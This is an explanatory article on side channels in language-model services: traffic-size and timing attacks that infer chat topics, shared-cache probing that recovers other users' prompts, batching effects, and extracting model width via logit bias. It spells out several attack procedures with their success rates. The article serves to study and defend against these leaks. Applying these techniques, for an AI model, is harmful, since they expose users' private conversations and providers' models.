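*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies revealed the length of every token. Some services sent each token in its own message. Others sent the whole answer so far with each new token, so the increase in message size gave that token's length.

Many different sentences can have the same token lengths. If every word is one token and each space counts with the word after it, "Your dismissal was probably unlawful" and "Your complaint was probably accepted" both have the lengths 4, 10, 4, 9 and 9. Weiss and colleagues point out that a sentence missing only a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions.

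The researchers narrowed down the possible wordings with a language model trained to turn sequences of lengths into sentences. The model used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next. It was also trained on sample answers from the assistant under attack, because the assistant tends to reuse phrases. It accurately reconstructed 27 percent of answers and correctly inferred the topic of 53 percent. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts models, said the method was as likely to produce a nearly perfect sentence as one in which only the conjunctions matched.

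### Timing

Token lengths are easy to hide, but the gaps between tokens can also reveal something about an answer's content. Many providers speed up their models with *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all together. This takes much less time than generating them one by one. Several tokens come out in a burst when the large model accepts them, but if it rejects one, it discards the rest of the draft and continues from there. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than difficult text.

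Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that response speed began to reveal how hard a prompt was as OpenAI optimised its service. In June 2023, GPT-4 answered easy and hard prompts at the same speed. By April 2024, its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, answered easy prompts twice as fast as hard ones. On ChatGPT's website, Carlini and Nasr used timing and message sizes to tell medical questions from programming questions with about 80 percent accuracy after a single answer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They could also identify which of ten languages the user was writing in about half the time.

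Timing attacks lose accuracy when a provider changes how it runs a model. A classifier that Carlini and Nasr trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, while their classifiers for two Claude models kept working for the whole month. Network congestion and server load also affect timing, as does another customer's cached prompt if it lets the model skip some computation.

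The bursts also show up in message sizes, which congestion does not affect. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions somebody had asked. On a server running vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, they succeeded 77.6 percent of the time, against 2 percent for guessing. Success fell to 24 percent when they set the model to choose its words more randomly. In another test, they trained on stand-in questions about common diseases without knowing the real questions, and they identified the disease or symptom correctly 20 to 40 percent of the time. Knowing exactly what people might ask gives an attacker a large advantage, but few attackers have that information.

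### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect whether a conversation was about one topic chosen in advance, the legality of money laundering. This is easier than reading an answer. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from major providers. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, once each. Random extra spaces in the questions kept caches from distorting the results.

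McDonald and Bar Or recorded the encrypted traffic on a cloud machine and kept only the sizes of the messages and the time between them. For each of the 28 models, they trained three kinds of classifier: a collection of decision trees, a neural network that reads sequences in order, and a small language model adapted to process sizes and times as if they were words. They tested the classifiers on 20 wordings of the question that they had left out of training.

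The *precision* of such a detector is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and its *recall* is the share of conversations on the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or combine the two in a score that averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50 percent, because nearly half of their conversations were about money laundering.

Classifiers scored above 98 percent on 12 of the 28 models in the paper's results table, although its text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71.2 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100 percent using sizes alone and 64 percent using timing alone. The two signals were about equally useful for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent roughly 55 tokens in each message.

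For this to work, the observer must be on the traffic's path and identify the connection to the AI service. They must also choose a topic in advance and train on thousands of labelled conversations, collected by using the same service. A different model or provider generally requires new data and retraining. An internet provider or a government could do this routinely, but a stranger in a café probably wouldn't bother unless they cared about one particular service.

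### When the topic is rare

Nearly half the conversations in the Whisper Leak test were on the target topic, but in real traffic almost none are. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, and a detector catches 90 percent of these while raising a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the others. Among a million conversations, 100 are on the topic and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 others. Its precision is

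$$\frac{90}{90+1{,}000}\approx 0.08,$$

so only about 8 percent of the people it flags had asked about money laundering. To be right even half the time, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to the same imbalance. For 17 of the 28 models, they report 100 percent precision at 20 percent recall, meaning that the detector would miss four in five target conversations but never flag the wrong person. At 50 percent recall, precision stayed at 100 percent for eight of these models and fell to between 0.2 and 10.5 percent for the other nine. None of the remaining 11 models exceeded 4 percent precision at 10 percent recall.

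The test included too few conversations to support the perfect scores. A score of 100 percent means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, which doesn't establish that its false-alarm rate is zero. Even if a classifier had correctly cleared all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.026 percent, the usual 95 percent upper limit. Its precision at 20 percent recall could then be only about 7 percent. Four models share a score of 10.5 percent, which is exactly what one false alarm in about 2,340 test conversations would produce, so a single question could make the difference between 100 percent and 10.5 percent. Microsoft, where both researchers work, also describes these precision figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

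The attack would be harder on real traffic in other ways. The unrelated questions were about things like rainbows and coding courses, and a detector that separates those from money laundering might still confuse money laundering with tax evasion. Every test conversation had one question and one answer, and the traffic came from cloud machines instead of phones on crowded networks. However, McDonald and Bar Or found that more training data kept improving the attack on the one model where they tested this, and they expect longer conversations to reveal more.

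Repeated observation could also make a weak detector useful. In the example, one flag raises the odds that a conversation is on the topic by a factor of 900, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. If the same person's next conversation is on the same topic and is also flagged, the odds rise to about 81 to 1. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which they often won't be. A tax accountant whose ordinary questions resemble the target topic would set off the detector repeatedly.

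Specialised services change the starting odds. The observer can usually see which company the worker's phone is contacting, so he may already know that she is using a legal assistant. If one in sixteen conversations on that service is about dismissal, the same detector would be right 98 percent of the time. But keeping false alarms at 0.1 percent would be harder, because every conversation is about law. The best evidence on this comes from *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which sorted conversations into ten medical topics or ten kinds of legal clause. On DeepSeek's chat website, it identified the right medical topic 98 percent of the time and the right kind of clause 93 percent of the time. On GPT-4o's developer interface, the figures were 73 and 81 percent.

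Zhang, Wu and colleagues then tried to recover whole conversations. Their system looks up known conversations with similar traffic, has a language model draft text that fits the observed sizes, and compares the traffic its guesses produce with the original traffic. They report recovering about 70 percent of the information in each conversation on average. They counted an attempt as successful if its meaning was at least 50 percent similar to the original, so a "recovered" conversation might correctly describe a dismissal during sick leave but get the dates and the employer wrong.

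### Agents

An AI agent, a system that plans its own steps and calls outside tools, produces more varied traffic than a chatbot. A web search produces a pause and then a burst of text, while generating an image ends with a large download. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7 percent accuracy.

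The agents someone uses over time hint at their job. For simulated users in occupations that use AI heavily, the top three guesses out of twelve included the correct occupational group 73.9 percent of the time. For 49 real participants, the rate was 69.1 percent, based on which agents they preferred to use.

Encrypted traffic can also reveal what agents are doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the task correctly about 85 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. With only one agent's traffic, its accuracy was 66.5 to 78 percent. When the classifier was trained on teams organised one way and tested on teams organised another way, accuracy fell from 83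 to 52 percent. These figures are probably higher than an outsider could reach, because the researchers ran all the models on their own server and gave the classifier a closed list of possible tasks.

*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) found that an observer could identify an agent's task 99 percent of the time when each kind of task was equally common and the timing data had no noise. On recorded agent traffic with nine kinds of task, accuracy was 67 percent, six times better than chance. The observer reached that level after seeing only the first 40 percent of the work, which left time to act before the agent finished. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 existing methods on agent traffic and found that they often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary ones.

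Agents also make it easier for an observer to prepare. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) used agents to browse websites in the style of different kinds of people, which produces labelled traffic without recruiting anybody. An employer who manages the worker's computer doesn't need any of this, because ordinary Windows monitoring can record which program looked up an AI provider's address (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

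### Padding, grouping and dummy traffic

Providers can disguise a stream by adding random characters to each message, padding every message to the same size, sending tokens in groups, mixing in dummy messages, or sending at a fixed rate whether or not a token is ready. Sending at a fixed rate applies Lampson's masking to a network, so that the pattern no longer depends on the content. An observer can still tell how long the whole answer is unless the dummy messages continue after it ends.

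| Defence | Measured effect | Cost | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Score on GPT-4o mini fell from 97.5 to 92.9 percent (McDonald and Bar Or); accuracy against speculative decoding fell by 70 percent (Wei and colleagues) | Up to 8.7 times the data in the second test | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Mistral |
| Padding to a fixed size | Accuracy fell by 98 percent (Wei and colleagues) | 230 times the data in each message | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own chat sites, combined with grouping (Zhang, Wu and colleagues) |
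| Groups of five tokens | Score on GPT-4o mini fell from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, with larger falls for most other models (McDonald and Bar Or) | Text arrives in larger steps | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba send groups of various sizes |
| Dummy messages | Score on GPT-4o mini fell from 98.1 to 93.3 percent (McDonald and Bar Or) | 2 to 3 times the traffic | No provider named |
| Fixed sending rate | Removes the timing signal (Carlini and Nasr) | 50 to 300 percent more data at one token every 10 milliseconds; under 10 percent more at 80 milliseconds, with a delay of 4 to 13 milliseconds per token | No provider named |

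A drop of four or five points matters a lot when the topic is rare. In the main Whisper Leak test, the classifier scored 93.4 percent on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini without padding, and its projected precision at 10 percent recall was only 2.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the padding experiment used different data, but it helps explain why McDonald and Bar Or consider random padding good enough against current attacks, even though the classifier still does far better than guessing.

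Grouping tokens has the lowest overhead of the defences because it adds no data. At 50 tokens a second, a group of five arrives every tenth of a second, and most readers would hardly notice. Its effectiveness varies between models. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, yet the attack still scored 99 percent against them. It scored 91 percent against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that these companies group tokens to reduce the number of messages, and that any privacy benefit is a side effect.

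Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. Most of the other fixes followed Whisper Leak, which McDonald and Bar Or began disclosing to providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had responded by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some providers declined to change anything, and several never replied. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a developer documentation page, describes the padding as on by default. Developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their own servers and OpenAI's.

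There is little evidence that these fixes work. Microsoft tested the padding on Azure, its own cloud service, and judged that the attack was no longer practical there. In the 2026 work on agents, Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on message size and could still identify the agents' task 54 to 59 percent of the time from the remaining pattern of bursts and pauses. Even perfect padding would therefore leave a team of agents quite recognisable.

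Users can do a little to protect themselves. Microsoft suggests avoiding sensitive topics on untrusted networks, choosing services that don't stream, and using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a device's traffic through another company's servers. A VPN would hide from the café which service the worker is using, but the VPN company could then watch the same traffic.

The legal assistant's answer also crosses several networks, and a provider's padding protects only the part of the route that the provider controls. The deployer's server receives the padded messages, takes out the text and typically streams it to the phone token by token. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built a chatbot this way on GPT, using a popular web framework. They identified the medical topic 92 percent of the time from the chatbot's traffic, compared with 73 percent from GPT-4o's developer interface directly.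 The chatbot had split OpenAI's groups of tokens back into single ones. In a simulation where the model's server padded its messages, they still identified the topic about 90 percent of the time from the chatbot's own stream. Of the seven kinds of deployment they studied, only the large providers' own chat sites were fully defended. To protect the worker in the café, the deployer would have to group or pad the text again before sending it to her phone, and the common web frameworks examined in the study had no built-in way to do so.

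## What shared caches and batches reveal to other customers

A provider runs many customers' prompts on the same machines, so one customer can learn about another's requests by sending requests and timing the replies, without access to the other's network traffic or logs. Most research on this concerns the prefix cache.

### How a model reads a prompt and what the cache keeps

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer it computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to decide how relevant each one is, and then mixes their values in those proportions. In "the firm dismissed the worker because she was ill", the query for "she" might closely match the key for "worker", so the value for "worker" would count for a lot. For token $i$, the mixture is

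$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key.

Both sums stop at $i$ because each token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Later text cannot change them, so servers store them in a *key-value cache* to avoid reprocessing the whole prompt for every new token of the answer. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this takes roughly one megabyte per token, or about three gigabytes for a 3,000-token prompt.

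A prefix cache keeps a prompt's keys and values after the answer is finished. If two prompts share an opening, their keys and values are identical up to the first token that differs, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains. "Help me translate this sentence into English" and "Help me translate this sentence into French" match until the last word. "Translate this sentence into English" shares no prefix with either because its first word is different.

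The legal assistant's standing instructions come first in every prompt, so the server can process them once and reuse the result for every user. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that a small model on one graphics processor (GPU) saved 68 milliseconds by reusing 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds by reusing 4,096. Providers pass on some of the savings as lower prices. DeepSeek announced in 2024 that its cache had cut prices by an order of magnitude.

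### What a fast reply gives away

Suppose the warehouse worker pastes her dismissal letter into the legal assistant, and the deployer's software places it directly after the standing instructions. Her manager, who wrote the letter, wants to know whether she has sought advice, so he opens his own account with the same assistant.

First he writes 19 fake letters of the same length, each with a different opening, and measures how long each reply takes to start. Nobody has sent these letters before, so the model has to process each one in full. The replies start after 450 milliseconds on average, and none starts before 410. Then he sends the real letter, and the reply starts after 340 milliseconds. All 20 prompts reused the cached instructions, so the reply probably started sooner because the letter was cached too.

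If nobody had sent the real letter, its time would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 20. The chance of it coming first would be

$$\frac{1}{19+1}=0.05.$$

With 99 fake letters, the chance would be 1 percent. The size of the gap is further evidence. If the fake letters' times have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the real letter's time is 5.5 standard deviations below their average.

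The manager gets only one useful measurement, because sending the letter puts it in the cache, and a second attempt would be fast whether or not the worker had ever used the assistant. He also has to try before the server discards her entry, which commercial providers do after about five minutes to 24 hours. A fast reply shows only that somebody sent this text, but few people other than the worker would have a copy of her dismissal letter.

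### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this kind of sharing in September and October 2024. They controlled both the "victim" and "attacker" accounts, so they could use new text for every trial and, unlike the manager, were not limited to one try.

In each trial, the victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending, and the researchers timed the first token. For comparison, they also timed prompts made of entirely new random letters. They collected 250 times of each kind. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of replies to matching prompts that arrived within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the share for new prompts. Their test, a one-sided version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest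 gap between the two:

$$D=\max_t\,[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)].$$

If 70 percent of the matching prompts and 10 percent of the new ones have received a reply after 400 milliseconds, the gap $D$ is at least 0.6. The researchers reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without caching. With 250 replies of each kind, the gap must be at least about 0.3 to meet that standard. One test cost less than nine dollars.

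"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, which matched the companies' documentation.

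A negative result from this audit is weak evidence that a provider has no cache. DeepSeek's replies reported how many tokens came from its cache, yet Gu and colleagues could not detect any difference in timing. The signal also faded to nothing as prompts got shorter, though it was fairly reliable for prompts of 1,000 tokens or more.

After the researchers disclosed their findings in October 2024, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. According to *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI now separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace within an organisation, Google by project and Amazon by account. The serving program vLLM still shares its cache among all users unless its operator changes the setting.

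These boundaries protect one deployer's prompts from another deployer. They would not stop the manager, because his requests and the worker's both reach the provider under the legal assistant's account.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

The manager tested a text he already had, but an attacker who wants to recover an unknown prompt has to guess its next token, check whether the guess is in the cache, and repeat. Gu and colleagues tried this and failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong guess makes every later guess useless.

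Wu and colleagues found a much clearer signal in SGLang, another serving program. When requests are waiting, SGLang can serve the one with the longest cached opening first, even if that opening is only one token longer. The attacker can then tell which guess was right from the order of the replies, without precise timing.

Suppose an attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are" from a prompt that continues "an IT expert". He uses a language model on his own computer to get three guesses for the next word, "an", "a" and "the". He then sends a group of identical dummy requests reading "Imagine you are %", followed by one request for each guess and then more dummies. The first dummies keep the machine busy, so the later requests have to queue, and those with the longest cached match are served first. The first dummies also put "Imagine you are %" in the cache, so each waiting dummy matches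 four tokens. The correct guess also matches four tokens, while the two wrong guesses match only three and go to the back of the queue. The attacker sees one guess come back between the two groups of dummies and learns that the next word is "an".

| Prompts tested | Recovered with no prior knowledge: fully / partly / not at all | Recovered user's input when the template was known: fully / partly / not at all |
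|---|---|---|
| 180 from a prompt marketplace | 56 / 102 / 22 | 170 / 4 / 6 |
| 153 that assign the model a role | 120 / 33 / 0 | 151 / 2 / 0 |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 / 101 / 0 | 997 / 3 / 0 |

Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95 percent with no prior knowledge, 99 percent for a user's input to a known template, and 98 percent for an unknown template. These figures count partial recovery. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 81 percent of all the prompts, but only 31 percent of those from the marketplace, which contain typos, emojis and odd symbols. The attack needs far fewer guesses when the template is known. In one case, 60 guesses were enough to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height from a health prompt, while recovering a whole marketplace prompt took 4,843 guesses on average, not counting the dummies.

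The test conditions favoured the attacker. Wu and colleagues ran one model on one GPU, the attacker used the same model to make guesses, and only one user was sending prompts in the tests behind the table. In a separate simulation with more users, the attacker began to recover shorter stretches of text at about 200 users, who together sent fewer than one request per second, because new requests pushed the target out of memory. The researchers did not test the attack on a public cloud, where the attacker's request might reach a different machine from the victim's. The study gives good reason not to share a cache on a quiet private server with this scheduler, but it is weak evidence that the attack would work on a large commercial chatbot.

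### Separate caches, salts and selective sharing

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache, commonly by *salting*. vLLM stores cached text in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a code computed from its tokens and the previous block's label. A salt is an extra value used to compute the first label, so it changes every label that follows. Two users with different salts therefore never have matching labels, even if they send identical text. vLLM added this option after the publication of a security vulnerability in 2025. The deployer of the legal assistant could use a different salt for each user, which would stop the manager's test, but the server would then have to process the standing instructions separately for each user.

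Separating caches by account reduces throughput more when users have more text in common. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, since strangers rarely send the same long text. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, simulated one workload made up mostly of continuing conversations and another in which accounts often used the same documents. Separate caches kept 94.5 percent of the throughput of full sharing in the first and 80.2 percent in the second.

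Pennas and colleagues designed CacheSolidarity to preserve more of the sharing. It records which user created each cached block. When a second user reuses another user's text, the system flags the last block they have in common. From then on, users can reuse text after that block only if they created it. They report up to 70 percent more reuse and 30 percent lower latency than with separate caches. In a busy legal assistant, this would probably stop the manager, because other users would already have triggered the flag at the end of the standing instructions.

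The system does not protect text when the attacker is the first to reuse it. Pennas and colleagues estimate that an attacker's first guess could recover 1.5 to 5 percent of prompts containing secrets, depending on the dataset. They assume the attacker guesses with a language model, but someone who already has the document will guess correctly every time.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) lets all users share the cache and delays suspicious replies instead. The system counts how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive opening. The first gets a normal reply. After that, the system holds that user's replies until about when they would have arrived without any cached text, while the GPU works on other requests. Three published attacks succeeded up to 92 percent of the time without a defence and at most 0.4 percent with Mirage. Public prompts were less than 2 percent slower than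 with no defence, and under heavy load the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches.

Yan and Zhang chose not to delay the reply to the first guess, because one guess is very unlikely to reveal an unknown secret. This reasoning works for passwords and medical details, but the manager needs only one guess, so he would send the real letter before the fake ones. A deployer can configure Mirage to delay the first reply too, but in Yan and Zhang's test this raised the wait for every sensitive request from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

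### Where the saved time goes

Delaying the reply to a guess may not hide a cache hit, because the hit also speeds up other requests. Serving programs process the queue in steps, each handling up to a fixed number of tokens. If the manager's letter is in the cache, the server skips about a thousand tokens of work, so it processes the requests queued behind the guess sooner.

Sun and Xiao turn this into an attack in *Where the Savings Go*. The attacker sends a guess surrounded by a burst of short, unrelated requests and times the responses to the unrelated ones. On an idle server, a guess that matched 1,024 cached tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Each request gets the full saving rather than a share of it.

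The attack's *advantage* is how often the attacker answers "cached" when the text is cached minus how often he does so when it isn't. An attacker who answers at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. On one server replaying real traffic at up to half its capacity, a single guess at the text gave an advantage of at least 0.98. The attack works best if no other customer's request joins the queue during the burst, which can last less than a tenth of a second. Perfectly disguising the reply to the guess still left an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on idle servers. With random delays on every reply, lowering the advantage to 0.1 required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds.

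Sun and Xiao then prove a general limit. Suppose an attacker's advantage in detecting any one account's copy of a text is at most $\varepsilon$, and $k$ other accounts have sent that text. Replace their copies with fresh text, one account at a time. Each replacement can change the probability of anything a given customer observes by at most $\varepsilon$, so all of them together change it by at most $k\varepsilon$. After the last replacement, the customer has nobody else's work to reuse. If the benefit is a number that can vary over a range $R$, such as a waiting time capped at $R$ seconds, then

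$$\text{average benefit}\le Rk\varepsilon.$$

If waiting times are capped at 2 seconds, five accounts have sent the text and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the customer can save at most 0.1 seconds on average. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the customer saves no time and only the provider benefits from sharing.

This limit applies to Mirage. Other people's cached text speeds up replies to ordinary users, so a fast reply must reveal something about that text. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, and Yan and Zhang tested only attacks that use the replies to the guesses. Mirage lets the GPU move on to other requests at full speed, which the attack with unrelated requests exploits. Mirage makes it much harder to recover an unknown prompt, but there is no good reason to think it hides whether a known text is in the cache.

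Isonomy, by the same two researchers, appears to contradict their own limit. It treats every request as separate by default and hides any use of another request's cached text, starting with the first guess. It calculates when, and on which machine, the reply would have been ready without the cached text, and holds the reply until about then. In tests on up to eight servers, the estimated advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. Throughput was 98.4 percent of the full-sharing rate, higher than with separate caches. But for the longest texts, the samples were so small that noise alone could produce an upper estimate of about 0.2.

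Isonomy disguises only the reply to the guess, so it is secure only if customers cannot see how the guess affects other requests. Sun and Xiao tested this on the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, then checked whether a separate short request sent just afterwards revealed which they had sent. The long prompt's own reply time distinguished it from the 64-token prompt with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.997. The separate request showed no effect beyond noise, and in the main runs its advantage was at most 0.037 with 95 percent confidence.

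The results are consistent because $k$ can be large. With 500 accounts and the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the formula allows a benefit of up to 10 seconds, so it imposes no restriction when waits are capped at 2 seconds. A large service can spread the saved time across so many customers that nobody can trace it to one request, and customers as a group still get faster service. On a single server, the customers next in the queue receive the saving and can measure it. Isonomy is therefore a reasonable design for a large provider that passes the same test, but a poor one for a company running a model on one or two machines.

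For smaller services, Sun and Xiao recommend salting, with the company that knows who the users are choosing the salt. In the legal assistant, that company is the deployer. In Isonomy's workload of continuing conversations, 89 percent of the reusable text came from the same conversation, so a separate salt for each user would keep most of the benefit of caching.

### How batching changes an answer

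Other customers' requests can also change the wording of an answer, even when nobody is attacking. A GPU handles several requests in one *batch* because this is much faster than running them one at a time. The model never mixes the text of one request into another, but the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up its arithmetic, which can slightly change the result.

A request's batch can change the model's output because GPUs round as they add, and the order of the additions can depend on the batch. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with $100+0.4$, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with $0.4+0.4=0.8$, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they perform enormous numbers of additions, so their totals can still differ slightly. When two candidates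 for the next token have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, which removes all deliberate randomness, but it still gave 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

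Removing the worker's question makes a batch smaller, which may change a word in the tenant's answer. The legal assistant can therefore fail the noninterference test even if an analyst ignores timing and looks only at the text.

This doesn't mean the tenant learns anything about the worker. If only the size of the batch affects the arithmetic, replacing her question with another of the same length leaves the tenant's answer unchanged. At most, the answer reveals a little about how busy the machine was, and even that is hard to infer because the tenant would need to know what the answer would have been in a batch of a different size.

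The numbers a service returns can reveal more when they depend on content. Gu and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's embedding model returned slightly different numbers when it used cached text, by about 0.0001 or less per entry. A customer who knew the normal result might have recognised a cache hit from this difference alone, even if the reply had been delayed. Isonomy does not cover such differences. Sun and Xiao also cite attacks that use the numerical output of a shared batch to learn about other requests. One, by Foerster and colleagues (2026), exploits dynamic quantisation, in which the data being processed determine how coarsely the server rounds numbers.

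## What ordinary answers reveal about the model behind them

A model's answers are one of Lampson's legitimate channels, and a provider can't close it without ending the service. Anyone with an account can collect answers, without timing replies or sharing a machine with a victim. Most of the secrets that leak this way belong to the provider, such as the size of its model and the abilities it paid to develop, but some belong to the people whose text was used in training.

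### Measuring a model's width

Before it picks the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the text so far. The length of that list is the model's *width*. For a prompt $p$, the last step is

$$z=W\,g(p),$$

where $g(p)$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the list of scores and $W$ is a fixed grid of weights with one row per token and one column per entry of the hidden state.

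Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the width is 4,096. Every list of 100,000 scores is then a mixture of the same 4,096 columns of $W$. After collecting the scores for 4,096 sufficiently varied prompts, an observer can write the scores for any other prompt as a combination of those. If $Q$ is the matrix that holds the scores for $n$ prompts side by side, its rank, the number of columns that are not combinations of the others, is

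$$\operatorname{rank}(Q)=\min(n,\,4{,}096).$$

With 3,000 prompts the rank is 3,000, so the observer knows only that the width is at least 3,000. The rank reaches 4,096 with 5,000 prompts, and adding more doesn't raise it. In practice, rounding makes the exact rank hard to measure, so researchers measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction and look for a sudden drop. The method finds the width a model actually uses. For GPT-2 Small, it returned 757, the number of dimensions the model uses, rather than the nominal width of 768.

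Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models that never showed customers a full list of scores. OpenAI's interface then returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let developers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite, $R$. If $y_i$ is the log-probability the interface reports for token $i$, then

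$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B.$$

For example, with a bias of 20 and reported values of −1 for the token and −12 for the favourite, the token's original score was 9 below the favourite's ($11-20=-9$). The observer needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width, not for the whole vocabulary. For a width of 4,096, collecting 4,200 scores for each of 4,200 prompts would take about 4.4 million requests, compared with 105 million for all 100,000 tokens.

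Carlini and colleagues worked out the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that every width was exactly right. Finding the width cost $1 for ada (1,024) and $2 for babbage (2,048). It cost $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose widths the researchers agreed to keep secret. They also recovered the entire grid $W$ of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, except for an unknown change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the shape of the collected scores narrows that unknown to a rotation, and shows that scores can also reveal a bottleneck one layer further down.

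This is a small loss for a provider. Width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered. OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities is not enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, then infer its score from the bias required. The best version of this method needs 3.7 requests per score, compared with a quarter of a request when log-probabilities are visible.

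### Copying a model's abilities

A competitor usually cares more about what a model can do than about its dimensions. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and adjusts the student to make those answers more likely. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer with tokens $y_1,y_2,\dots$, training reduces

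$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The formula uses only the teacher's text, so hiding the teacher's scores does not prevent distillation. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful for training. A student model learns much more from an answer that goes through the notice period, the sick note and the contract in turn than from "the dismissal was probably unlawful". AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

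In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
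|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No count given |
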